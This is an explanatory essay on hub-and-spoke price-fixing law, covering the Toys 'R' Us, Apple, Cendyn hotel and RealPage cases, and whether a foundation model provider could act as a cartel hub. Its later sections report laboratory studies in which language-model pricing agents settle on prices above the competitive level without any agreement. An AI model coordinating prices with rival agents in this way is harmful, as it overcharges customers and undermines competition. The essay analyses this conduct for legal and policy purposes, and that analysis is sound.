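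The evidence was more direct in *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, a Seventh Circuit case with an opinion by Judge Diane Wood (2000). Toys "R" Us, the country's largest toy retailer, sold about a fifth of all toys in the United States at an average markup of 30%, while warehouse clubs such as Costco added about 9%. From 1992 it responded to the clubs by negotiating separately with its suppliers until about ten had agreed to sell the clubs only special packs or items that no other shop carried. According to the FTC's *Opinion of the Commission*, the goal was to stop shoppers from comparing prices.

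The toy makers were reluctant because the clubs were a growing outlet, and a maker that gave them up could lose sales to any rival that did not. So the head of merchandising at Toys "R" Us carried the message "I'll stop if they stop" from one maker to another. A Mattel executive confirmed that the company had limited its sales on the understanding that its competitors would do the same. At least seven makers joined on this condition. During the boycott, the retailer collected complaints about makers that broke the terms. Costco's toy sales, which had grown by 51% between 1991 and 1993, then fell by 1.6% while its total sales rose by 19.5%. Toys "R" Us gained because it no longer had to cut its prices to match the clubs'.

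FTC Commissioner Orson Swindle, in *Opinion of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, accepted that the vertical agreements were illegal but found no rim. He argued that the makers depended so heavily on Toys "R" Us that each had reason enough to comply on its own. Saravia and Gilbert (2026), in *Analyzing Economic Incentives in "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracies*, raise a related puzzle. If the retailer could credibly threaten to drop a large maker, separate deals should have been enough, but if it could not, the makers might have been expected to refuse together. Saravia and Gilbert suggest that the makers may have had a motive of their own, since cheap toys at the clubs could have pulled down prices in other shops.

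These are fair objections to an inference drawn from incentives alone. But the FTC also had testimony from executives that they would not act unless their rivals did. Wood conceded that reasonable people could read the record differently, but she had to decide only whether substantial evidence supported the FTC's finding.

In *United States v. Apple* (2015), the Second Circuit considered a hub that was new to the market. Amazon was selling many new e-books for $9.99, which the big publishers thought was too cheap. Shortly before the iPad went on sale in 2010, Apple signed contracts with five of the six largest publishers. Each publisher would set its own retail prices, up to agreed caps, pay Apple a 30% commission, and match in Apple's store any lower price offered elsewhere. If Amazon kept selling a book for $9.99, the publisher would have to charge $9.99 at Apple too and would keep only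 about $7. It could avoid this by making Amazon accept the same kind of contract, but it risked retaliation if it confronted Amazon alone.

Apple therefore told the publishers how many of their rivals were signing. The five then moved Amazon to the new terms, and e-book prices rose. Apple knew that the publishers wanted higher prices and that each was more willing to act if the others did too. In return, Apple could open a bookshop that earned a fixed commission and did not have to compete with Amazon on price.

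### Why cartels use a hub

Rivals that want to keep prices high have to settle on a price, notice when one of them cheats and punish the cheating. Harrington (2026) explains in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* how a supplier can help with all three, drawing on *Hub-and-Spoke Cartels*, his 2021 book with Luke Garrod and Matthew Olczak. A manufacturer can coordinate shops by promoting a suggested retail price, and monitor them through staff who see the shelf prices when they visit. It can also limit, delay or refuse supplies to punish a shop that undercuts the others.

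The courier example shows how much monitoring can matter. Suppose the four firms have agreed to charge $9, and one of them could earn an extra $10,000 a month by secretly undercutting the rest. When the others find out, all four charge $8 for two months, which costs each firm $12,000 a month, and then return to $9. Getting caught therefore costs the cheat $24,000. Cheating is worth it if the others take three months to notice, because it brings in $30,000, but not if a hub reports it after one month, when it has brought in only $10,000. Even if detection still took three months, a hub could make cheating unprofitable by withholding supplies worth more than $6,000 to the cheat.

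Harrington thinks a company that sells pricing advice can do all three jobs better than an ordinary supplier. It can change its recommended prices as demand changes and set different ones for different groups of customers, which is hard to do with a suggested retail price. Its clients regularly send it their actual prices, so it can easily see who is following the advice and cut off those who are not. The more useful its forecasts are, the more a client loses by leaving, and the higher the markup the company can build into its recommendations before clients drop out. Such cases are hard to judge because a valuable service gives firms both a good reason to subscribe and a stronger basis for a cartel.

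A hub's motive for helping is less obvious, because a supplier normally loses sales when its customers form a cartel and sell less. Suppose a company leases vans to all four couriers and earns 20 cents on each parcel they carry. It earns $19,200 a month when they charge $8 a parcel and $16,000 when they charge $9. The couriers together gain $48,000 a month from the higher price, so they could easily cover the van company's $3,200 loss, but they would need a way to make the payment.

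Saravia and Gilbert, who work at the consultancy Cornerstone Research, describe two reasons why a firm might join a conspiracy among competitors at another level of the supply chain. It may fear punishment if it refuses, or it may receive a share of the profits. In a US insurance case, the plaintiffs alleged that insurers paid a broker extra commissions and that the broker arranged sham bids for them. In another case, a large insulation contractor allegedly helped manufacturers raise prices together, and the manufacturers allegedly agreed to charge the contractor's rivals more than they charged the contractor. Both cases settled before trial.

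How a software company charges can also affect its motives. If it charges a flat subscription, it earns more by winning clients than by raising their prices, and a client may well prefer software that helps it undercut its rivals. Saravia and Gilbert conclude that the company then has only a weak incentive to organise a cartel. The models Harrington discusses instead assume that the company designs its algorithm to maximise its clients' joint profits. Which assumption fits depends on the company's contracts. A fee tied to clients' profits would be some evidence of a motive to collude, though many legitimate advisers also charge for results.

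### What the hub must know and do

A hub is liable if the spokes have a common scheme to restrict competition and the hub knowingly joins or organises it, even if the hub does not compete with them. When a company that sells pricing advice coordinates its clients in this way, Harrington considers it as liable as they are.

The hub also does not have to share the spokes' motive. The Third Circuit cited its own 1992 decision in *Fineman v. Armstrong World Industries*, which held that firms at different levels of a supply chain must share a commitment to the scheme but need not share a motive. The toy makers wanted to depend less on Toys "R" Us, and the boycott made them depend on it more. Liability does not separately require that the hub gain from the scheme, although gain helps explain why a hub would take part.

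The spokes do not have to speak to each other. The hub usually carries the assurances they would otherwise exchange, as Interstate did with one letter and Toys "R" Us did over many conversations. Among other things, the FTC's order against Toys "R" Us barred the retailer from passing one supplier's complaints, plans or intentions about sales to discounters on to another supplier, which shows that this behaviour most concerned the agency. Harrington suggests that comparable evidence against a company that sells pricing advice would be messages in which it tells each client that the algorithm will produce prices above the competitive level, urges the client to follow them, and makes clear that the other clients have heard the same.

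Courts have not settled the minimum that counts as a rim. In *Interstate Circuit*, the justices went beyond their factual findings and said that an agreement among the distributors "was not a prerequisite to an unlawful conspiracy", because it was enough that each took part knowing that the plan called for joint action. Read broadly, this could cover any group of rivals that sign up with a supplier after learning that the others have been asked. *Howard Hess* points towards a narrower reading, since the conspiracy claim there failed even though the plaintiffs alleged that every dealer knew about the others. The two decisions are compatible if knowingly accepting an invitation to act together counts as agreement, and if a plaintiff must allege facts showing that the invitation was made. Four couriers that learn they use the same software have not necessarily been invited to act together.

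### Per se or rule of reason

Once a court has found a rim, the spokes' agreement to fix prices is illegal per se. The hub can object that its own contracts were all vertical, so the court should judge it under the rule of reason. Only that standard would let the hub defend itself by showing that its product made the market work better.

The judges in *Apple* split two to one on this. The majority held that the restraint at issue was the publishers' agreement to raise e-book prices, and that the per se rule applied to Apple because it had organised that agreement. Apple relied on a sentence in *Leegin*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision on minimum resale prices, which said that a vertical agreement made to facilitate a cartel would be unlawful under the rule of reason. The majority answered that the sentence was about vertical agreements and did not protect a firm that had joined the publishers'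 horizontal agreement. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented because he thought that Apple's role was vertical and that the court should have weighed the value of a new competitor in a market where Amazon had about 90% of sales.

The majority has the better argument about who belongs to a conspiracy. Otherwise the organiser of a cartel could improve its legal position simply by being a supplier rather than a competitor. Jacobs's concern is stronger where the hub offers something customers could not otherwise get. The Supreme Court declined to hear Apple's appeal, and the Second Circuit's decision binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel-pricing software, the Third Circuit likewise required a horizontal agreement among the spokes for a per se violation.

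Courts scrutinize boycotts a little more than price fixing before applying the per se rule. Wood first checked that Toys "R" Us had a dominant position, that the boycott cut the clubs off from products they needed to compete, and that no plausible gain in efficiency justified it. The retailer argued that the clubs were taking advantage of its spending on advertising and stock, but the toy makers paid for nearly all of this. Toys "R" Us spent $199 million on advertising in 1994, of which only $750,000 was its own money.

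A powerful hub can be liable even without a rim. The FTC also found the retailer's separate agreements with toy makers illegal, and in *Interstate Circuit* the U.S. Supreme Court held that Interstate's contracts with the distributors broke the law whether or not the distributors had agreed with one another.

### A supplier that knows and keeps selling

To test the definition, suppose a manager at the van-leasing company hears that the four couriers have agreed to charge at least $9, and the company keeps leasing them vans on its usual terms. There is a rim, the company knows about it, and the couriers could not run their cartel without vans. But the company has done nothing to bring the couriers together or hold them to the price, and it loses $3,200 a month because of the agreement. It has therefore probably not joined the conspiracy.

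In *Kotteakos*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted with approval the lower court's remark that thieves who sell their loot to the same receiver of stolen goods do not become partners just because each knows he deals in stolen goods. That comparison concerns only the thieves, so it does not settle whether a supplier is liable. Two older criminal cases are closer because they involve suppliers. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to treat sellers of sugar, yeast and cans as members of a bootlegging conspiracy without proof that they knew of the conspiracy itself. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had for years sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. Morphine was tightly restricted, and the company had encouraged large orders with discounts, so the Court could infer that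 it meant to help him distribute the drug illegally.

Vans are more like sugar than morphine, since almost everyone who leases one has a lawful use for it. The company's position would change if it helped to run the cartel, for example by delaying vans for a courier that charged $8.80, passing one courier's complaints to another, or accepting a higher rent for helping to keep the price up.

The case is harder if the company doesn't change what it does. Say it has always sent its customers a monthly report on how many miles each courier's vans have driven. It then learns that the couriers use the report to catch cheats, because a firm that secretly cuts its price carries more parcels and drives further. If the company keeps sending the report, it is providing its normal service, but it is also knowingly doing the cartel's monitoring. *Falcone* and *Direct Sales* support different conclusions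 about liability here. The outcome would probably depend largely on whether the report was still useful for anything else and whether the company could easily have left out the rivals' figures.

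## Pricing software vendors in court

Hotel guests and renters in the United States have sued several companies that sell pricing software, along with the hotels and landlords that use it. These vendors resemble the provider in Case 3 of the courier example, which collects private data from competing firms and recommends a price to each.

Two federal appeals courts have ruled on such claims, with opposite results. In both cases a trial judge had dismissed the complaint at the outset, so the appeals judges had to assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. Their rulings show what a plaintiff must allege to avoid dismissal, but do not establish what the software actually does.

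### The Las Vegas hotels

Both cases concern software from Cendyn, a hotel technology company. Its main pricing product, GuestRev, continuously takes in a hotel's prices and bookings and recommends room rates at least once a day. A hotel can set it to "autopilot", which sends the recommended rates straight to its booking system. Staff need special permission to override a recommendation. Another tool, RevCaster, gathers competitors' public prices.

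In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), people who had rented hotel rooms on the Las Vegas Strip sued Cendyn and several hotel operators, including Caesars, Wynn and Treasure Island. Their hub-and-spoke claim alleged that the hotels had agreed among themselves to license Cendyn's pricing software and follow its prices. They also alleged that Cendyn's separate licences with each hotel, taken together, had pushed up prices, a claim that didn't require any agreement among the hotels. The trial judge dismissed both claims, and the plaintiffs dropped the hub-and-spoke claim on appeal. Judge Carlos Bea, writing for the Ninth Circuit, therefore had to assume that the hotels had no agreement with one another.

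Bea concluded that the remaining agreements, the hotels' software licences with Cendyn, did not restrain competition in renting out rooms on the Strip. Each licence required the hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply software. The hotel could still use other products and charge what it liked, and it had as much reason as before to undercut its rivals. He compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. Each hotel might start charging for a late check-out, and prices might rise, but the hotels would still compete just as hard. Since he found no restraint on the room market, he did not need to apply the rule of reason.

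Bea also declined to call the licences vertical, because he saw the software as a back-office service, like tax advice, rather than an input into a hotel room. Vendors can still be liable. Bea wrote that competing hotels would form a hub-and-spoke conspiracy if they agreed to follow recommendations that none of them had to accept. In 1960, the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association over a non-binding price list because the dealers had agreed to use it as a starting point.

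The plaintiffs pointed out that Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate for its recommendations. Bea thought a hotel might accept that many because it trusted the advice or found it convenient. The hotels also signed up over about a decade, starting with Caesars in 2004.

He left two questions open. He noted that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential information with the others. The plaintiffs alleged that each hotel gave Cendyn private data, but not that Cendyn used it to advise anyone else. He also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade when it independently gives an outside company binding power over its prices. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, so the ruling stands in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers.

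### The Atlantic City casino-hotels

Guests who sued casino-hotels in Atlantic City, including Caesars, Borgata and Hard Rock, described Cendyn's software differently. In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, they alleged that it analysed each hotel's private prices and occupancy alongside its competitors', then produced new rates for each hotel several times a day and uploaded them automatically. According to the guests, every hotel knew that its rivals were supplying this data, and knew that the rivals knew it too. They also alleged that Cendyn had told the hotels they could charge significantly more if all of them used the platform.

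The trial judge found no rim (an agreement among the competitors themselves) and dismissed the case. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on 29 July 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the reversal the first federal appeals ruling to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss.

The judges looked first for parallel conduct. Between 2017 and 2019, according to the complaint, the hotels' occupancy fell 8% while their room revenue rose about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The trial judge had objected that the hotels adopted the software at different times over 14 years. The guests, however, relied on the hotels' continuing use of the software from mid-2018 and on how prices then moved, and did not claim that the conspiracy began when the hotels signed up. The Third Circuit added that software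 that learns from data could become a means of collusion years after a hotel buys it.

Hard Rock, which opened only in 2018, was an exception to the pattern. Its prices showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose. The comparison between 2019 and 2022 also spans the pandemic, which could have changed both prices and occupancy without any cartel.

The guests also pointed to plus factors. They said the hotels had a motive to collude because they had struggled with debt and weak cash flow for years after the 2008 recession. They also said the market suited collusion because it had few competitors and was hard to enter. The Third Circuit accepted that such facts often prove little, because they also fit tacit coordination.

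The judges gave more weight to the claim that the hotels had acted against their own interests. A casino-hotel has an extra reason to fill its rooms, because guests gamble. State reports cited in the opinion show that casinos brought in about 72% of the industry's revenue in 2017 and rooms only 11%. The guests argued that a hotel with falling occupancy should therefore have cut its rates, unless it knew its rivals would not cut theirs. The Third Circuit found this persuasive and could "think of no other explanation".

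Hotels might also have raised prices because they concluded that bargain hunters were not worth attracting. Suppose they used to rent 100 rooms at $100 and now rent 95 at $125. Their room revenue has risen from $10,000 to $11,875, so the higher price is more profitable unless each of the five lost guests would have brought in more than $375 at the casino. In the Las Vegas case, Bea considered a similar shift from filling rooms to maximising profit and saw nothing anticompetitive in it. The guests' argument is stronger when applied to a single hotel. If one hotel had stayed at $100 while its rivals charged $125, it could have taken many of their customers, so it is harder to explain why none kept its price down.

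The remaining plus factors were signs of a traditional conspiracy. Besides the exchange of data, the guests cited industry events where the hotels could have conspired, publications that showed which hotels used Cendyn, and a sudden change in how the hotels set prices. They quoted a former Cendyn executive who had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce. They also alleged that Cendyn had led discussions with hotel managers about avoiding price wars.

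The hotels answered that they kept the final say over their prices. But according to the complaint, they accepted 90% of Cendyn's recommendations. The complaint also says Cendyn told them to override its rates only in extreme circumstances and scored each hotel on how often it overrode them. The Third Circuit held that an agreement on prices can exist even if rivals sometimes depart from the agreed prices, although the claim might fail if they did so routinely.

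The trial judge had also wanted more detail on how the algorithm combined the hotels' data. The Third Circuit thought this unfair to plaintiffs who had not yet had discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents. It borrowed a comparison from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting FTC chair, who said that if a man named Bob isn't allowed to collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

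The ruling sends the case back to the trial court, where the guests will need evidence. The judges said they were drawing no conclusions about how Cendyn's software works.

### How far the rulings conflict

Lawyers disagree about how much the two decisions conflict. Alston & Bird (2026) sees a split between the courts in nearly identical cases. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see only a potential conflict that could lead to Supreme Court review. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* describes the Atlantic City ruling as the first appeals court decision to directly address what a plaintiff must plead to allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy run through an algorithm.

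This last description explains why there is little direct conflict between the two rulings, and each court could have decided the other's case the same way. The Ninth Circuit never decided whether the Las Vegas hotels had plausibly agreed with one another, because the plaintiffs had dropped that claim. The Third Circuit did not decide whether separate licences alone restrain trade. Only the Atlantic City guests claimed that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data.

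The Third Circuit disagreed more sharply with the trial judges. The New Jersey judge had followed the Nevada judge's earlier dismissal of the Las Vegas claims. Holland & Knight (2026) links these dismissals to the plaintiffs' failure to adequately allege that the software relied on pooled, sensitive information. The Third Circuit found that allegation in several paragraphs of the Atlantic City complaint. Much of the dispute is therefore about how precisely plaintiffs must describe software they cannot inspect.

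Still, the appeals judges read the same facts differently. Bea saw a 90% acceptance rate as a sign of trust or convenience, while the Third Circuit saw it as evidence of an agreement. The difference matters to any vendor whose advice is good enough that customers usually follow it.

If discovery shows that the software never combines hotels' data, the Atlantic City guests will lose their strongest argument. If it shows that the software does combine the data, travellers elsewhere could bring the claim that was missing from the Las Vegas case.

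### The renters' case against RealPage

The largest dispute concerns the rent-software company RealPage. From late 2022, renters brought class actions against it and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers. The courts combined the cases in Nashville before Judge Waverly Crenshaw. In December 2023 he let the main claims over ordinary apartments proceed, but under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. He found the most persuasive sign of an agreement was that each landlord had supplied private data knowing that its competitors did the same.

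Many of the landlords have since settled. Crenshaw gave final approval on 15 October 2026 to 37 settlements with 41 defendants. The settlements total $359,925,000, according to Hausfeld's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*. Law360's *IN RE*, a timeline of the case, reports that two large landlords, Equity Residential and Mid-America, agreed to pay $56 million and $53 million. According to Freshfields, landlords in the first group of settlements promised to stop giving RealPage private data for its recommendations and to stop using its software to the extent that it relies on competitors' private data.

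These payments do not show that the landlords broke the law. The landlords denied wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court has not decided who is right. Landlords had reason to settle even a case they might have won, to avoid years of litigation.

RealPage is not on the website's list of settling defendants. Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) reports that the lawsuit has been settled, but *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, from Robins Kaplan, one of the firms representing the renters, says it continues against additional defendants. Several states are also pursuing claims. Crenshaw ruled in July 2026 that five attorneys general could seek fines and court orders against RealPage and the landlords, but not damages for residents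 whose claims the private settlements covered. A judge cancelled the District of Columbia's March 2027 jury trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

### The Justice Department's information-sharing theory

The U.S. Justice Department sued RealPage separately in August 2024 and later added six property managers. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains its settlement with RealPage, sets out two claims under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

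One of the government's theories was that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share and use sensitive information, including rental applications, renewal offers, signed leases and occupancy forecasts. Under this theory the agreement is the exchange of information itself, so the government does not have to prove that the landlords also agreed on rents. That makes the case easier to prove in one respect, but exchanging information is not illegal per se, as the Third Circuit also noted, so a court would normally have to examine its effects.

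In its other claim, the Justice Department alleged that landlords had agreed to use software designed to align their prices. It pointed to built-in rules, called guardrails, that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. It also cited meetings where landlords discussed pricing strategies, and a saying used by RealPage and landlords that a rising tide lifts all ships. This claim resembles the one that failed in Las Vegas, because it starts from each landlord's separate contract with the vendor. But here the government also alleged that the software pooled data and was designed to move rents together.

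RealPage settled in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the terms the following May. WSOC-TV, a television station in Charlotte, reported that the settlement does not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing. The terms distinguish between running the software and training the models behind it:

- When the software recommends a rent, it can generally use only the property owner's own private data and information available to the public.
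- When RealPage trains a model, it can use landlords' private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in effect. Its three existing models cannot distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on such data cannot distinguish areas smaller than the whole country.

A vendor under the same rules could train one model on old records from all four couriers, but could not use one courier's current bookings to advise another. The Justice Department tied the exact limits to rental housing, where most leases last a year, so a year-old price is usually out of date. In parcel delivery, where prices change faster, a shorter delay might be enough.

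The settlement makes a narrow exception for buildings with little history. If an owner has less than two years of usable records, RealPage may use data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also use a "synthetic curve", an assumed relationship between rents and demand that contains no private data. Competing buildings with different owners cannot share the same curve, because the Justice Department saw a shared curve as a way to align prices. Of all the terms, this restriction comes closest to the problem of rivals sharing a foundation model, since it limits a common input that contains no private data. But it binds only RealPage, which accepted it in negotiations, and no court has held that the law requires it.

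Other terms bar RealPage from making it harder for landlords to reject a recommendation and require that each landlord choose its own settings for accepting recommendations automatically. Any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for private data and stop hosting discussions of pricing strategy. A monitor will check its compliance for three years, with a possible extension.

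The government has sought similar terms from landlords. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the property manager Willow Bridge would bar the company's own pricing software from combining private data from buildings with different owners, even for training. It would also bar Willow Bridge from using outside software that rewards it for accepting recommended rents, and from agreeing with other landlords, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular product. Willow Bridge could still use any product that met the terms of the RealPage settlement.

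In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, renters sued Yardi, a competitor of RealPage, and landlords that used its software. A federal judge in Seattle let the case proceed in December 2024 and applied the per se rule, which Crenshaw had declined to do. The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in 2023. Agri Stats collects figures from meat processors and sends them detailed reports on the industry, which the government alleged they used to limit supply and raise prices. A federal judge in Minnesota refused to dismiss that case in May 2024. A vendor can therefore face an information-sharing claim even if it doesn't use an algorithm to recommend prices to each customer.

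### The facts that mattered

The table compares how the appeals judges treated five kinds of allegation, and what the Justice Department did about each in its case against RealPage.

| Allegation | Las Vegas hotels | Atlantic City hotels | Justice Department and RealPage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled non-public data | Not alleged, and the judge noted that it might have changed the analysis | Alleged, and central to the ruling | Basis of the information-sharing claim. The settlement restricts it |
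| Delegation of prices | 90% acceptance did not matter because hotels could refuse | 90% acceptance supported an agreement | Landlords must control their own settings for automatic acceptance |
| Enforcement by the vendor | Staff needed permission to override, which was not a restraint | Limits on overrides and scoring made an agreement more plausible | RealPage cannot obstruct overrides |
| Marketing | Boasts about acceptance carried little weight | Warnings about price wars counted against the defendants | The "rising tide" phrase supported the claim about aligned prices |
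| Knowledge of rivals' use | Not enough without an agreement | Supported a common plan, because each hotel allegedly knew the others supplied data | Landlords met to discuss pricing, and the settlement bars RealPage from hosting such talks |

Pooled data is the clearest difference between the winning and losing cases. The Las Vegas case also involved high acceptance rates and restricted overrides, though not the alleged scoring, and the plaintiffs lost. The comparison is imperfect because they had also dropped their hub-and-spoke claim. The Third Circuit relied on the combined allegations, so its decision does not show that pooled data alone would have been enough.

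### Whether giving data to a vendor suggests an agreement

Harrington argues that sharing data with a vendor is weak evidence of an agreement, because sharing is often in a firm's own interest. For example, a courier that wants a forecast of its demand has to share its booking data, whatever its rivals do.

Sharing data can also be profitable for a customer when the vendor pools it. Suppose pooled forecasts save a courier $2,000 a month by showing it where to send its vans, but the vendor also uses the courier's bookings to advise rivals, which costs the courier $1,500 a month in lost business. The courier gains $500 a month by joining, even if its rivals compete as hard as before. If it lost $5,000 in business instead, joining would leave it $3,000 a month worse off, and it would need another reason to join, such as expecting rivals to keep their prices up.

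The Third Circuit was much more suspicious. It wrote that firms rarely have a legitimate reason to let competitors benefit from their sensitive data in the circumstances the guests described. It cited William Kovacic and colleagues (2011), who count passing information between competitors as a "super plus factor". It also cited one of its own earlier decisions, which treated exchanging confidential prices as a possible act against a firm's own interest.

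That view underrates how much a firm can gain from pooled data. A new hotel has few records of its own, and even the RealPage settlement lets owners in that position use data from elsewhere. Better forecasts also do not always help a cartel. The opinion itself cites a 2019 paper by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better forecasts can make firms more tempted to undercut one another when demand is strong.

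Harrington's argument easily explains why a hotel gives a vendor its own bookings. It explains less well why the hotel lets the vendor use its current prices and vacancies to advise the hotel across the street, particularly if older data or data from other cities would produce forecasts almost as good. Courts could therefore ask what a customer would have lost by keeping its current data out of the pool. If it would have lost very little, its decision to share is better evidence of an agreement.

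Pooling data can also do harm when it isn't evidence of an agreement on price. A landlord that knows its neighbours are nearly full has less reason to offer a discount, even if it joined the pool only for better forecasts. The Justice Department's information-sharing theory addresses this harm directly, because it treats exchanging data as the agreement to be judged.

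## Whether a model provider fits the definition of a hub

Cendyn and RealPage each built software to recommend prices in a single industry. The other US lawsuits that Harrington lists, over rental equipment and out-of-network medical care, also target companies that sell pricing advice. A foundation model provider differs from these companies because its model can draft an email or write code as readily as it can price a parcel.

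A general web search and a search of research preprints found no ruling that a foundation model provider was the hub of its customers' cartel. Neither search covered court dockets, so a pending complaint or an unreported order could exist. Mondaq's *Antitrust Authorities Rethink Coordination for the Digital Age* reports that no case has yet tested business practices in which AI agents make the decisions. Any verdict on the four courier cases therefore rests on analogy with other kinds of hub, and a court could disagree with it.

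### The argument against the provider

A plaintiff who wanted to treat the provider as a hub could argue from five premises:

1. Each deployer has a contract with the provider.
2. The provider's model sets each deployer's price or strongly shapes it.
3. The deployers know that their rivals use the same model, and they rely on this.
4. The provider knowingly shares in that scheme.
5. Competition is restrained as a result.

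The provider's contracts with deployers are the spokes, and the deployers' reliance on one another is the rim. A supplier that sells to a cartel is a hub only if it knowingly participates in the cartel.

Whether the provider fits the definition depends largely on what "rely" means. A courier that expects its rivals not to cut their prices relies on them in an innocent sense, but this is only tacit coordination. A conspiracy requires what the Third Circuit, quoting older cases, calls a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". The plaintiff would have to show that each courier adopted the model, or followed its prices, on the understanding that the others would do the same.

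**Contracts.** This premise is easy to satisfy when couriers buy directly from the provider. If a courier buys dispatch software instead, its contract is with the application developer, which may be the better candidate for the hub. If the couriers downloaded an open-weight model, their only link to its developer may be a licence. The provider does not need to serve every rival, since the software in the Atlantic City complaint allegedly coordinated prices for "a majority of the market". But if only two of the four couriers used the provider's model, that shared provider alone would not easily explain why all four charge $9.

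**Influence on price.** In the laboratory markets, prices depended on both the model and its instructions, and the right instructions could remove the overcharge entirely. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* treats this sensitivity to plain-language instructions as a difference between language-model agents and older pricing algorithms. The courier or its software developer writes the instructions and could tell the agent to undercut every rival by ten cents. The provider therefore influences the price but does not choose the pricing goal.

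**Reliance on rivals.** The couriers in Case 1 may well know that they share a model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for instance, let the company name its customers publicly unless they opt out. But each courier holds its price at $9 because it can see its rivals charging $9. It would have the same reason if the couriers' agents ran on different models, or if human managers set the prices. At a March 2026 conference covered by MLex (2026), the law professor Eric Posner said that firms using different algorithms could also end up with effectively collusive prices. He thought antitrust law would have to change a great deal to deal with this.

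**Knowing participation.** In *Falcone*, the Supreme Court required knowledge of the conspiracy itself, so it is not enough for a provider to know from published research that pricing agents sometimes coordinate. The provider in Case 1 does not know that the four couriers have a scheme, and if they rent the model through a cloud reseller, it may not see their requests at all. In Case 3 the provider designed the pool. In Case 4 its own sales staff told each courier about the others, and a company is generally responsible for what its staff say in the course of their work.

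**Restraint.** High prices alone do not satisfy this premise. In a passage of the Las Vegas ruling quoted by the law firm Steptoe, the Ninth Circuit required "a causal link between the contested agreement" and the restraint. Customers in Case 1 overpay, but no agreement causes it. The agents in Case 4 work exactly as they do in Case 1, where the price reached $9 without any sales pitch, so the pitch in Case 4 may not have affected the price. An agreement to fix prices is illegal even if it fails, but customers who sue for damages have to show that the agreement cost them money.

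| Premise | Case 1: public prices | Case 2: agents settle on a floor | Case 3: pooled data | Case 4: sales pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each courier has a contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model sets or shapes the price | Shapes it | Shapes it | Recommends it directly | Shapes it |
| Couriers rely on each other's use | No | Only if the agents' bargain counts as the firms' own | Yes, if they know of the pool and count on rivals to follow its prices | Yes, if they signed up because their rivals had |
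| Provider knowingly shares in the scheme | No | No | Yes, if it knows the couriers rely on each other | Yes, if the pitch was an invitation to stop competing |
| Competition is restrained as a result | Prices are high, but no agreement caused this | Yes, if there is an agreement | Probably | Uncertain, because prices might have been the same anyway |
| Provider is a hub | No | No | Probably, if the couriers knew of the pool | Plausibly |

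Harrington has proposed a way to detect an agreement among a vendor's clients from their prices. If they have an agreement, their average price should rise with the share of competing firms that use the vendor's product; otherwise, it should stay about the same. For example, the test would point to an agreement if couriers using the product charged $8.10 in cities where one firm in four has it and $9 in cities where all four do.

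The test could mislead a court if the agents run on a general model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Gemini agents charged about 1.85 on average when two of the four sellers used DeepSeek, and 2.29 when all four used Gemini. Prices rose with adoption without any agreement. Harrington also suggests auditing the algorithm after discovery, but a general model has no separate pricing formula to inspect. An auditor would have to run the couriers' agents, with their actual instructions, in simulated markets.

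### How a general model differs from Rainmaker

The software in *Cornish-Adebiyi* belongs to a product family called Rainmaker, which Cendyn acquired in 2019. According to the guests, the software continuously took in each hotel's current data and used it to help set rivals' rates. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, which supported the guests' appeal, calls such software an "algorithmic cartel manager".

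A general model has no comparable flow of data. Training fixes its weights, and afterwards it answers each request using only those weights and the text in the request. The booking figures that one courier's agent uses to work out a price do not change the weights, so they cannot affect the next courier's answer. DLA Piper's *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026) likewise notes that a language model in its standard configuration does not pass user-specific information between competitors in real time.

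Contracts add some protection. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic may not train models on customers' content and must treat that content as confidential. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. These promises can change. Anthropic, for example, can amend its terms on 30 days' notice.

The two kinds of product can also differ in how they treat a customer who disagrees. Cendyn allegedly discouraged hotels from overriding its prices. The merchant agent described in Anthropic's *Commerce agent* instead holds each proposed change until someone approves it outside the chat. The software also checks the change against limits, such as a maximum price move, both when the agent proposes it and when it is applied.

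### What would make the model a pool

A provider could lose these differences in several ways, some of them through ordinary product decisions.

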